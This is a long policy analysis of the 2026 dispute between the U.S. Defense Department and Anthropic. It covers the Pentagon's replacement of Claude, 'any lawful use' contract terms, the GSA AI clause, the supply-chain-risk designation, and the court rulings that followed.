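The Pentagon went on using Claude for months. Several former defense officials and contractors told the BBC that the department was still using it in late September for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They called it a critical tool for sorting very large amounts of information. One said that Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's products, including its powerful Mythos models, throughout the controversy. Most of these sources spoke anonymously, and some work in the business. Their account fits a federal judge's finding in August that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it a risk, as reported in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

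It is hard to tell what the military would have lost without Claude. A model that finds the three relevant reports among ten thousand saves analysts a great deal of time, but analysts did this work without one in earlier wars. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* describes a television interview in which Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of labor to four. Sankar's company sells the system, and he was describing all of it, not Claude alone. But if he is even roughly right, a command that has moved its 50 planners to other jobs can't return to the old method in the middle of a war.

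Working this fast also makes the military depend on the software's assessments. That dependence may have contributed to the American strike that killed more than 100 schoolchildren in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Clubic, Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar disputes this and thinks human error is more likely. Poulson cites reporting that attributes the strike partly to an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency record that listed the school as a military target. Overreliance on Maven and the outdated record could both have contributed, since a tool that sorts targets faster also passes along old mistakes faster. Sankar said he didn't know when the final report would be ready.

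### Replacing it

The department missed its deadline by more than a month. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, and MeriTalk received the same statement (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

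The BBC's sources said Claude was embedded in Maven and still in wide use in late September, but Michael said Maven had switched away from it long before. The sources may have had older information, or some units may have kept a version that headquarters didn't count. It's also unclear what Michael was counting when he said 90 percent. The remaining 10 percent could be a very different amount of work if he meant users than if he meant systems.

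Sankar said in mid-October that Claude had "already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as the replacements, along with open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can run on their own machines. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy, and neither published a test comparing the old and new models on the same task.

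By November Michael was using narrower language. Asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also excluded supply-chain work and the uses Anthropic refuses to allow, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That might be a loose way of saying no, or it might leave room for defensive cybersecurity, since in May he had described Mythos as a separate matter for the whole government because it was good at finding and fixing software flaws. The best reading of all these statements is that other models have replaced Claude in military operations, and that some use elsewhere is possible.

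The replacement took about seven months, from late February to early October. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay shows these systems are "not just plug and play". Replacing the model itself may be easier than adapting the work built around it. Teams had written instructions that worked well with Claude, connected its output to other software, and learned how it tended to behave. For example, an analyst might have learned that Claude tended to miss vehicles under trees, and would then have to find out what Grok tends to miss. A former senior official told the BBC that people inside the government were concerned about moving to OpenAI and other tools.

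Seven months is a long time during a war but short by military standards; the department couldn't replace the F-35 in seven years. The department depended on Claude enough to keep using it against the secretary's wishes, but not enough to make him give in. Anthropic also used little of its leverage. According to Clubic, it offered in March to help with the move to another system.

Michael said the department had been wrong to rely on a single model from any company, because the leading company changes so often. The department now has several models installed, so the next replacement should be quicker, and a supplier that knows this will have less bargaining power. But the department still depends on having some frontier model, so it remains exposed to any demand that all the suppliers make together.

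The Pentagon has also become more dependent on Palantir. Maven stayed in place while the models inside it changed, and each new model makes the platform more useful. Sankar has argued that institutions should be able to pick and switch models freely, and he presents this as a driver of Palantir's growth. Because Palantir sells the platform that the models run on, it has reason to favor competition among model developers. Palantir earned two-fifths of its 2024 revenue from the U.S. government, so Palantir and the Pentagon probably depend on each other more than the Pentagon and any frontier developer do.

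Even so, some officials miss Claude. One told Vincent that they pay for it personally and can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's restrictions, including the inability to build agents there. This seems to conflict with the department's claim that users have set up hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal. Access may vary, or the official may have wanted a more capable kind of agent.

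### Executives in uniform

People also move between the companies and the military, and some work for both at once. On June 13, 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Sankar of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. They were to serve about 120 hours a year as technology advisers while keeping their civilian jobs.

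The unit more plausibly gives the companies influence over the Army than the Army influence over the companies. Its reserve officers take an oath and follow orders on duty, but the orders cover Army work, so no general can tell Weil, as a lieutenant colonel, what OpenAI should build. An executive who advises the Army on how to adopt AI, however, can unintentionally describe its needs in terms that suit his employer's products. The Army said the officers would stay out of decisions that could benefit their companies. That rule is easy to apply to a contract award but much harder to apply to general advice, since almost any advice to use more AI benefits a company that sells it.

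Seven weeks after Sankar's commission, the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The agreement combined 75 existing contracts, which suggests that officials had been preparing it for a long time, and there is no evidence that Sankar was involved. Still, the timing shows why such appointments make people suspicious. Sankar was also the Army Reserve officer who assured the public on television that replacing Claude had caused no trouble.

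Former officials also take jobs in the companies. Paul Nakasone, who led both the National Security Agency and U.S. Cyber Command, sits on OpenAI's board. A director with his background can explain to engineers what a military customer needs, and personally knows many of the people who decide what to buy. In October 2025 Cyber Command gave OpenAI its $3.5 million training contract. Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had taken steps to manage a real or apparent conflict of interest, and the company didn't reply. He also reports that Anthropic hired Steve Sloss, a former Palantir employee, to sell to the intelligence agencies.

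The movement of people between government and contractors is not unique to AI. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that 14 large defense contractors employed more than 1,700 people who had recently been senior or purchasing officials in the Defense Department. Detachment 201 is unusual because its members hold military and company positions at the same time. The OpenAI engineers who work inside military commands are in a similar position, but only OpenAI employs them.

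### Has the industry captured its buyer?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire the regulation meant to control them and have it run for their benefit. Critics of military AI make a similar argument about purchasing. In their view, the companies tell the department what it needs and then sell it the product, while officials who hope for an industry job later don't scrutinize the purchases too closely.

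The government has taken advice on AI from executives at companies that sell technology to the military. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend what the government should do about AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its 15 members included Oracle's chief executive and senior figures from Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Google. In 2021 the commission urged the Defense Department to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025. In 2022 the four companies won the military's main cloud contract. Under the 2025 agreements, the department also asked frontier developers to inform its AI strategy.

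However, the department's treatment of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the idea that any one company has captured it. In early 2026 Anthropic's software was more deeply embedded in classified work than any rival's, and it was being used in a war. The department still expelled the company over a disagreement about terms, accepting months of disruption and a legal fight.

The department can discipline one supplier and still believe what all of them want it to believe, that the military needs frontier AI quickly and in large quantities. This weaker form of capture is more plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to be corrupt. Officials have few people outside the companies to ask, because most experts on the newest models work for the companies that make them, and the rest can rarely see the models before release. Replacing Claude with four or five competing products did nothing to weaken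 the belief and gave more companies a reason to encourage it.

Yet much of the enthusiasm comes from inside the military. One official told Vincent that staff must run any piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office, a rule meant to force them to learn. As far as anyone knows, no company wrote that rule, but it still creates dependence. Officers may want these tools because they have seen them work, because China is buying similar ones, or because their superiors reward people who use them. But the enthusiasm isn't universal, and another official at the same conference warned the department to "not oversell" its progress.

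The department's response to a disappointing product would be better evidence of its independence than board memberships. If an independent test showed that a model made targeting staff slower or less accurate, a buyer acting on its own judgment would cut back, while one captured by its suppliers would probably order the next version. The Army's failed headset contract with Microsoft is a mixed example because the Army changed contractors but kept the idea.

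## Do the government's standard terms make rival companies act alike?

The Defense Department can swap one AI model for another more easily if every supplier has accepted the same conditions. In January 2026 it set out to make an "any lawful use" term standard, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, without further limits set by the supplier. Once every rival has accepted this term, a company that wants to keep its own limits has to give up the sale.

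### The January 2026 directive

In an AI strategy memo of January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the under secretary responsible for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to all of the department's contracts for AI services (Department of War, 2026). He also wrote that the department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) took the order to mean that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to the department's use of force in general.

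Hegseth also gave the CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for a model's "objectivity" and told it to arrange for suppliers' newest models to reach the military within 30 days of public release. Objectivity and the 30-day schedule were both to become primary criteria for choosing what to buy. He added that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", presumably meaning the risks of a model that doesn't reliably do what people intend.

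The memo contains no contract wording, and it leaves open whether a company may attach exceptions and who decides whether a disputed use is lawful. It binds officials, so a supplier encounters the term only when negotiating a sale. The order covers "contracts", but the 2025 agreements with the four frontier companies are other transaction agreements, which legally aren't procurement contracts. The department still pressed for the same freedom in those agreements.

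### What Anthropic refused and OpenAI signed

Anthropic's 2025 contract had no "any lawful use" term. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter account that relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that the contract expressly banned mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that strike without a human in the decision chain. The department later asked to loosen those bans.

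The two sides apparently came close to a deal. They had agreed on most of the wording and had probably settled the question of weapons. The department offered to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate", but Anthropic's lawyers saw those two words as a way out of the promise. Near the end, Anthropic offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main law on spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States. In return, it did not want to have to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The department was willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on the data analysis. If the newsletter's sources are right, the talks failed over this one use of the model, although in public the department was demanding unrestricted lawful use.

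OpenAI began negotiating on a Wednesday and signed that Friday, February 27. OpenAI has published some of the clauses.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | No "any lawful use" term without exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | A ban on mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", "consistent with applicable laws" |
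| Personal data from brokers | No bulk analysis of data on Americans | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people with such data |
| Autonomous weapons | No use without a human in the chain of decisions | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Technical safeguards | Model refusals, screening software and company engineers, possibly without a contractual right to them | "Full discretion" over its safeguards, according to OpenAI, and use only through the cloud |

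OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The published weapons clause doesn't support that claim, since it forbids only what other rules already forbid. OpenAI relies more on keeping its models in data centers and off the weapons themselves. A drone that has lost its connection couldn't use such a model to choose a target. But a model in a data center could still choose targets and send the coordinates to a weapon. thezvi reports that Anthropic considered this restriction unimportant for a similar reason.

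Google's and xAI's terms for classified networks remain unpublished. The May 2026 announcement gives "lawful operational use" as the purpose for all eight suppliers, including OpenAI, whose published terms contain exceptions. The shared phrase therefore doesn't show whether the other seven have exceptions or asked for any.

### Which limits the government can outlast

On paper, a contractual ban, like the two in Anthropic's 2025 contract, is the hardest limit to get around. The government can't rewrite it alone, and OpenAI says it could end its own contract if the government broke the terms. But a supplier first has to discover the breach, which is difficult on a classified network. The government can also wait for the contract to expire or, as it did with Anthropic, ask for new terms sooner.

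A contract term that limits the government to lawful uses adds little, because the government already has to obey the law. A former CIA lawyer argues in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* that a use that is only arguably illegal wouldn't breach such a term. Courts have clearly settled few national security questions, and people who want to sue over a secret program may be unable to show that it harmed them. Few statutes limit which weapons the military may use, and the lawyer finds none of them relevant to AI.

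OpenAI says its contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes in law or policy can't loosen them. The wording only partly supports this. It cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by date, January 25, 2023, but lists the privacy laws without saying which version applies. The main weapons clause depends on what "Department policy" requires, and the department can change its own policy. Hegseth's memo also set up a monthly board that can waive requirements that don't come from statute. According to thezvi, almost all the legal opinions on OpenAI's claim reject it.

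Technical safeguards work differently, because they can stop a request before anyone argues about it. OpenAI runs classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. As long as the company operates them, an official can't simply turn them off, but can ask for a change or use another supplier. A company may also lack the right to refuse. People on both sides of the Anthropic talks reportedly believed that once a contract allowed all lawful uses, the supplier could no longer design its safeguards to block a lawful request. OpenAI thinks it can, and the blacked-out "System Oversight" section of its contract may show who is right. The right to refuse matters little with an openly available model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, because a unit with the files and enough skill can retrain the model to refuse less.

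A published usage policy is the weakest of the four against a government customer. The company can change the policy at any time, and the government can override it with one sentence giving the contract precedence. The policy protects the company better when the contract refers to it, as OpenAI said its 2025 pilot did.

### A search for phones in Tulsa

Suppose an Army command buys a year of phone-location and travel records for everyone in Tulsa, Oklahoma, from a data broker. (The example uses an Army command because OpenAI says intelligence agencies would need a new agreement.) The phones' owners clicked through a privacy notice, and no judge issued a warrant. An analyst then asks a model which people went to a certain mosque and also booked a trip to New York. The question comes from Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, whose comments on OpenAI's contract thezvi reproduces.

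Under a plain "any lawful use" term, the analyst can probably go ahead. Carson says that current law already lets intelligence agencies use commercial databases to analyze Americans. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it didn't believe it needed a warrant to buy phone-location data. The law developed when searching such data took a team of analysts days or weeks. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) calls lawfulness a minimum standard and warns that AI could widen surveillance by drawing inferences across many datasets, even if the government obtained each one legally.

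Under the limit Anthropic wanted, the model wouldn't do the search, because the company declined to provide bulk analysis of such data on Americans.

OpenAI's terms can be read as forbidding the search or allowing it. Most readers would think the March amendment forbids it, since the amendment mentions commercially acquired personal information. Carson also tried reading it as an "evil" department lawyer would. FISA uses "surveillance" for intercepting communications, so studying purchased records wouldn't count. "Tracking" suggests following a particular person over time, and "monitoring" also implies persistence, so neither would cover a single search for unknown people. On this reading, the contract doesn't forbid the search. Carson himself thinks that the new language, read in good faith, goes beyond current law, and he presents the hostile reading only as one that officials might adopt.

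The former CIA lawyer also found that "U.S. persons and nationals" covers citizens and permanent residents but leaves out undocumented immigrants and people visiting legally for a short time. The amendment would not cover a search limited to the excluded groups, even if every disputed word had its ordinary meaning. OpenAI's classifiers might still block such a search, if the contract lets them.

### Terms for civilian agencies

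Common terms now reach well beyond defense. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance on putting the principles into contracts. The office called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026). Because of that phrase, a company that bills for a model that breaks the rules could face triple damages for false claims. The Defense Department's guidance on "unbiased" AI applies the same idea to military purchases.

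The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for federal agencies, then tried to go much further. On March 6, a week after Hegseth ordered the phase-out of Anthropic, it published its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have given the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and overridden conflicting commercial terms. It would also have barred a model from refusing a request because of its maker's "discretionary policies", although the maker would not have had to retrain it. Together, these terms would have removed a usage policy and much of a safeguard for non-military agencies.

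GSA's AI clause would also have bound companies that never dealt with the agency. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs and uses another company's AI model. The firm would have had to vouch for the model's developer, even though it had no power to negotiate the developer's standard online terms. Kelsey Hayes, a procurement lawyer, called the attempt to subordinate commercial terms "jaw-dropping" in FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*.

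GSA softened its proposed clause in two steps. The June 17 redraft capped what a supplier would owe for removing a model and required GSA to give written notice and time to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of it (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19 for new GSA solicitations. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

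The final clause drops most of its ideological language. A supplier must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure its model to be accurate and objective, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can still run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it can suspend use of a model at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the supplier pays at most 25 percent of the order toward removing the model.

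Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) confirms that the clause still overrides the supplier's commercial agreements. Companies can therefore keep their usage policies only where those policies don't conflict with the clause. If the clause no longer grants a license for every lawful purpose, a policy against building malware, for example, may not conflict with it. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes rules on data, foreign control and human oversight, but mentions neither the license nor the ban on refusals. GSA may have dropped both, or the news summary may have left them out.

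Integrators remain responsible for meeting the clause even when they don't control the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), so they will presumably ask every developer for similar promises. Rival developers could then have matching obligations to dozens of customers without having signed the clause themselves.

### Boeing and the choice of targets

Hegseth compared a company that limits military use of its model to Boeing choosing targets for the aircraft it sells. His concern about authority is serious, because voters can remove a president who misuses a bomber but not the management of an AI company. In practice, if five suppliers had five sets of limits, a planner in a crisis would need to remember which model could help with which task. A developer that runs its model in the cloud can also change it overnight, whereas Boeing can't remotely alter an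 aircraft it has delivered.

Critics answer that a model's refusals are part of the product. Developers train language models to decline some requests, whereas a bomber has no training that affects which missions it will fly. The training that stops a model from helping a fraudster may also stop it from ranking people for a strike. Asking the supplier to remove that training is more like asking Boeing to build a different aircraft, which Boeing may refuse to do. The Boeing comparison therefore supports leaving the decision to strike with the government, but it is a weaker reason to require a supplier to provide a model that will assist with every strike.

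Standard clauses are normal in federal buying and usually harmless. Every contractor accepts similar rules on invoices, audits and labor. But for commercial software, the government has generally tried to work with the seller's usual license, and Mondaq notes that GSA spent a decade accommodating such terms before its March draft. According to thezvi, limits on use are ordinary in defense contracts, and the "all lawful use" wording is unusual. If so, the January directive is new because it makes the absence of such limits a standard term.

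### Common terms or coordination?

Companies can behave alike without coordinating. Petrol stations on the same road charge similar prices because they can read each other's signs. When a large buyer deals separately with competing suppliers, antitrust law requires more than similar behavior to find an agreement among them. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toymakers, including Mattel and Hasbro, to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the retailer had organized an agreement among the toymakers, because each had accepted the restriction on condition that its rivals did too.

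No public evidence shows that kind of condition among the AI companies. Thezvi reports that OpenAI thought antitrust law prevented it from discussing terms with Anthropic, so the two never did. The department was negotiating with both and knew what each would concede. It could use one company's acceptance to press the other, which gives a buyer an advantage but doesn't make the suppliers partners.

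OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies. If the department had agreed, the terms might have been both more uniform and more restrictive, because other suppliers could have claimed OpenAI's limits for themselves. Uniform terms remove differences between suppliers, as critics say, but they don't always favor the buyer. That depends largely on whether every company ends up with the strictest supplier's limits or the loosest's.

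The companies also have less formal ways to reach common positions. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) described secret safety measures under discussion and companies pitching ideas to keep federal contracts coming. The Defense Department's planned working group would bring rivals together with their customer. If a company there agreed to drop a limit on the condition that the others did too, that agreement would be much closer to the toymakers' arrangement.

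Some common commitments don't involve a purchase. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic signed even though the Defense Department was removing its products. The White House can evidently get rivals to make the same promise without buying anything from them, so matching behavior alone is poor evidence that procurement caused it.

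### Effects on the models everyone uses

There is little public evidence that these terms have changed a commercial model. Claude Gov is separate from the public Claude, and the disputed "minimal refusal rates" wording concerned a special version of OpenAI's models. OpenAI says it isn't supplying the military with models that lack safety training. The GSA clause also bars suppliers from training on government data without authorization, though Mondaq reports that they can keep general improvements that don't contain or reveal that data.

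Two requirements could still affect public models. GSA's accuracy rule covers how a company designs and trains a model, and a company won't want to train a frontier model twice for one customer. Hegseth's 30-day target leaves little time to build a military version after a public release. A developer that expects to sell to both markets may find it cheaper to make the original model pass the government's tests. If several rivals prepare for the same tests, their products could become more alike in those respects, even if each company works alone.

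There are hints that the government's terms make companies act alike on political bias. OpenAI published a method for measuring it in ChatGPT in October 2025, and Anthropic published one for Claude in November, a few months after the neutrality order. The order may have encouraged them, but a company with hundreds of millions of users also has a commercial reason not to look partisan, and the timing doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

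Company policies on military work had begun to converge well before the January directive. OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. The "any lawful use" term came later, so it can't have caused either change. The prospect of defense sales, a shift in opinion inside the companies, and competition from China may have contributed.

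Ordinary customers have pushed the companies to differ. After OpenAI signed its February deal, so many people turned to Claude that it passed ChatGPT as the most popular app in Apple's store, The Decoder reported. OpenAI announced stricter limits on surveillance three days after signing. A company that earns almost all its money outside the military can gain more from having visibly different limits than from a defense contract.

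## What happens to a company that refuses the terms?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of its models. It earned so little from government contracts that it could afford to lose the Defense Department as a customer. A private customer would have gone to a rival, but the government also tried to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and from every company that sells to the military. Two federal courts have since reached different conclusions about whether the government acted lawfully.

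### The ultimatum and the ban

The most detailed public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the broader of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Until the dispute, the department had treated Anthropic as a trustworthy supplier. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its records contain no supply-chain concern before March 2, 2026. Throughout that time, Anthropic's contract terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

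In fall 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, and the department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft wording by email for three months.

On Tuesday, February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, which the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production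 Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on Thursday, February 26. He accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

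At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Defense Department got six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't cooperate during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Defense Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

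The paperwork came afterwards. Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here". On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered its organizations to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by September 1, and to write the ban into contracts with defense companies.

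Civilian agencies had moved even faster, although they had no part in the dispute. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the State Department told staff in a message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use a Claude model. The Treasury, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security followed within days.

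### What the two statutes allow

Hegseth's determination rested on two laws. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign-made parts could leave military networks open to attack. It applies to national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons. The secretary may exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that "an adversary" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain that finding to Congress.

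The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives executive agencies generally a similar power. Its definition covers actions that "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system, as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that supported Anthropic in court. Agencies can use shortened procedures under FASCSA when national security is urgently at stake. Companies must challenge FASCSA actions in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits.

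Neither law gives the secretary general control over whom a contractor does business with, and § 3252 is especially narrow. The Justice Department told the California court that the designation wouldn't stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A contractor could even use Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, as long as Anthropic wasn't a formal subcontractor on the job.

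FASCSA restricts more of a contractor's defense work. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) explains that the department has used it to bar contractors from hiring Anthropic as a subcontractor on any work for the department, but not on work for others. Standard contract clauses may also require companies to identify and report any use of Anthropic's products in government work, and to stop if the department tells them to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) predicts disputes over ordinary office uses, which companies will have to settle case by case.

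The table compares how each measure would affect a hypothetical aerospace company that builds military systems and also runs a booking service for a civilian airline.

| The company's use of Claude | § 3252 | FASCSA | Hegseth's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is a subcontractor on a missile-tracking system | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Anthropic is a subcontractor on an Army payroll system | Allowed, because payroll isn't a national security system | Barred | Barred |
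| Engineers use Claude as a general tool to write defense software | Allowed, according to the Justice Department | Possibly reportable, and barred if the department says so | Barred |
| Claude answers airline passengers' questions | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

The last row shows why the post was so threatening. A company with billions of dollars in defense contracts would have had to give them up to keep a chatbot for airline passengers, and few would have done that. The government eventually conceded that no statute authorized this part of Hegseth's order. But he never withdrew it, and at a hearing in March the government's lawyer wouldn't agree to a court order blocking it. Lin pointed out that the department didn't need a law to make the threat work, since it could quietly stop giving contracts to companies that ignored it.

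### March and April: one court blocks, the other waits

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the President's ban, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation until she could decide the case. She wrote that the measures seemed designed to punish the company, and that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026). She also rejected the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could be branded a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*, 2026). The injunction didn't require the department to buy anything from Anthropic.

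Lin had no power over the FASCSA designation, so Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that one. On April 8 three judges unanimously refused. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and, without answering them, weighed the harm to each side. Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but suspending the designation would make the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during the war with Iran. The judges considered the company's risk "relatively contained", partly because Amodei had said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected.

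The court left the designation in place while it considered the case, and it put the case on a fast schedule because Anthropic's objections were substantial. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, calling the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", which overstated it.

### The August judgment

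In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She decided the case without a trial because the important facts weren't in dispute.

A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving it would have responded the same way without the speech. Lin relied heavily on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The penalties came one day after Amodei's public statement. For two years before that, the department had accepted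 the same two restrictions without calling them a security risk.

The government answered that the department had lost trust in Anthropic because the company refused the contract term, not because of the publicity. Lin found this unconvincing because the government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If that was the real fear, signing on February 27 wouldn't have removed it. She also thought officials who truly feared sabotage wouldn't have kept negotiating with the company or discussed using its Mythos model for sensitive work.

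The fear of sabotage turned out to have little technical basis. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior mid-operation. Anthropic said in sworn evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Michael dropped the claim about mid-operation interference within a week of making it in court, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the same could be said of many software suppliers.

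Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by penalizing it before telling it the grounds and letting it respond. The lack of advance notice mattered because the company could easily have corrected the memo's mistaken account of its technology.

She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in § 3252, which she read as covering covert acts and not open disagreement about a contract. She found that Hegseth had broken the law's procedures as well. He asserted that no less intrusive measure was available but didn't discuss any in the record or in six identical notices to Congress. The department's regulation calls for a risk assessment from the under secretary responsible for intelligence, but Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the department, wrote it instead.

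Anthropic lost one claim outright, that the President had exceeded his constitutional authority. On some of the claims, Lin also ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

Lin's separate order on remedies declared the government's actions unlawful and permanently barred the agencies from carrying them out, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The order canceled the § 3252 designation and the ban on contractors' commercial dealings. Lin refused to delay it for even seven days. The department could still stop using Claude and choose other suppliers by lawful means.

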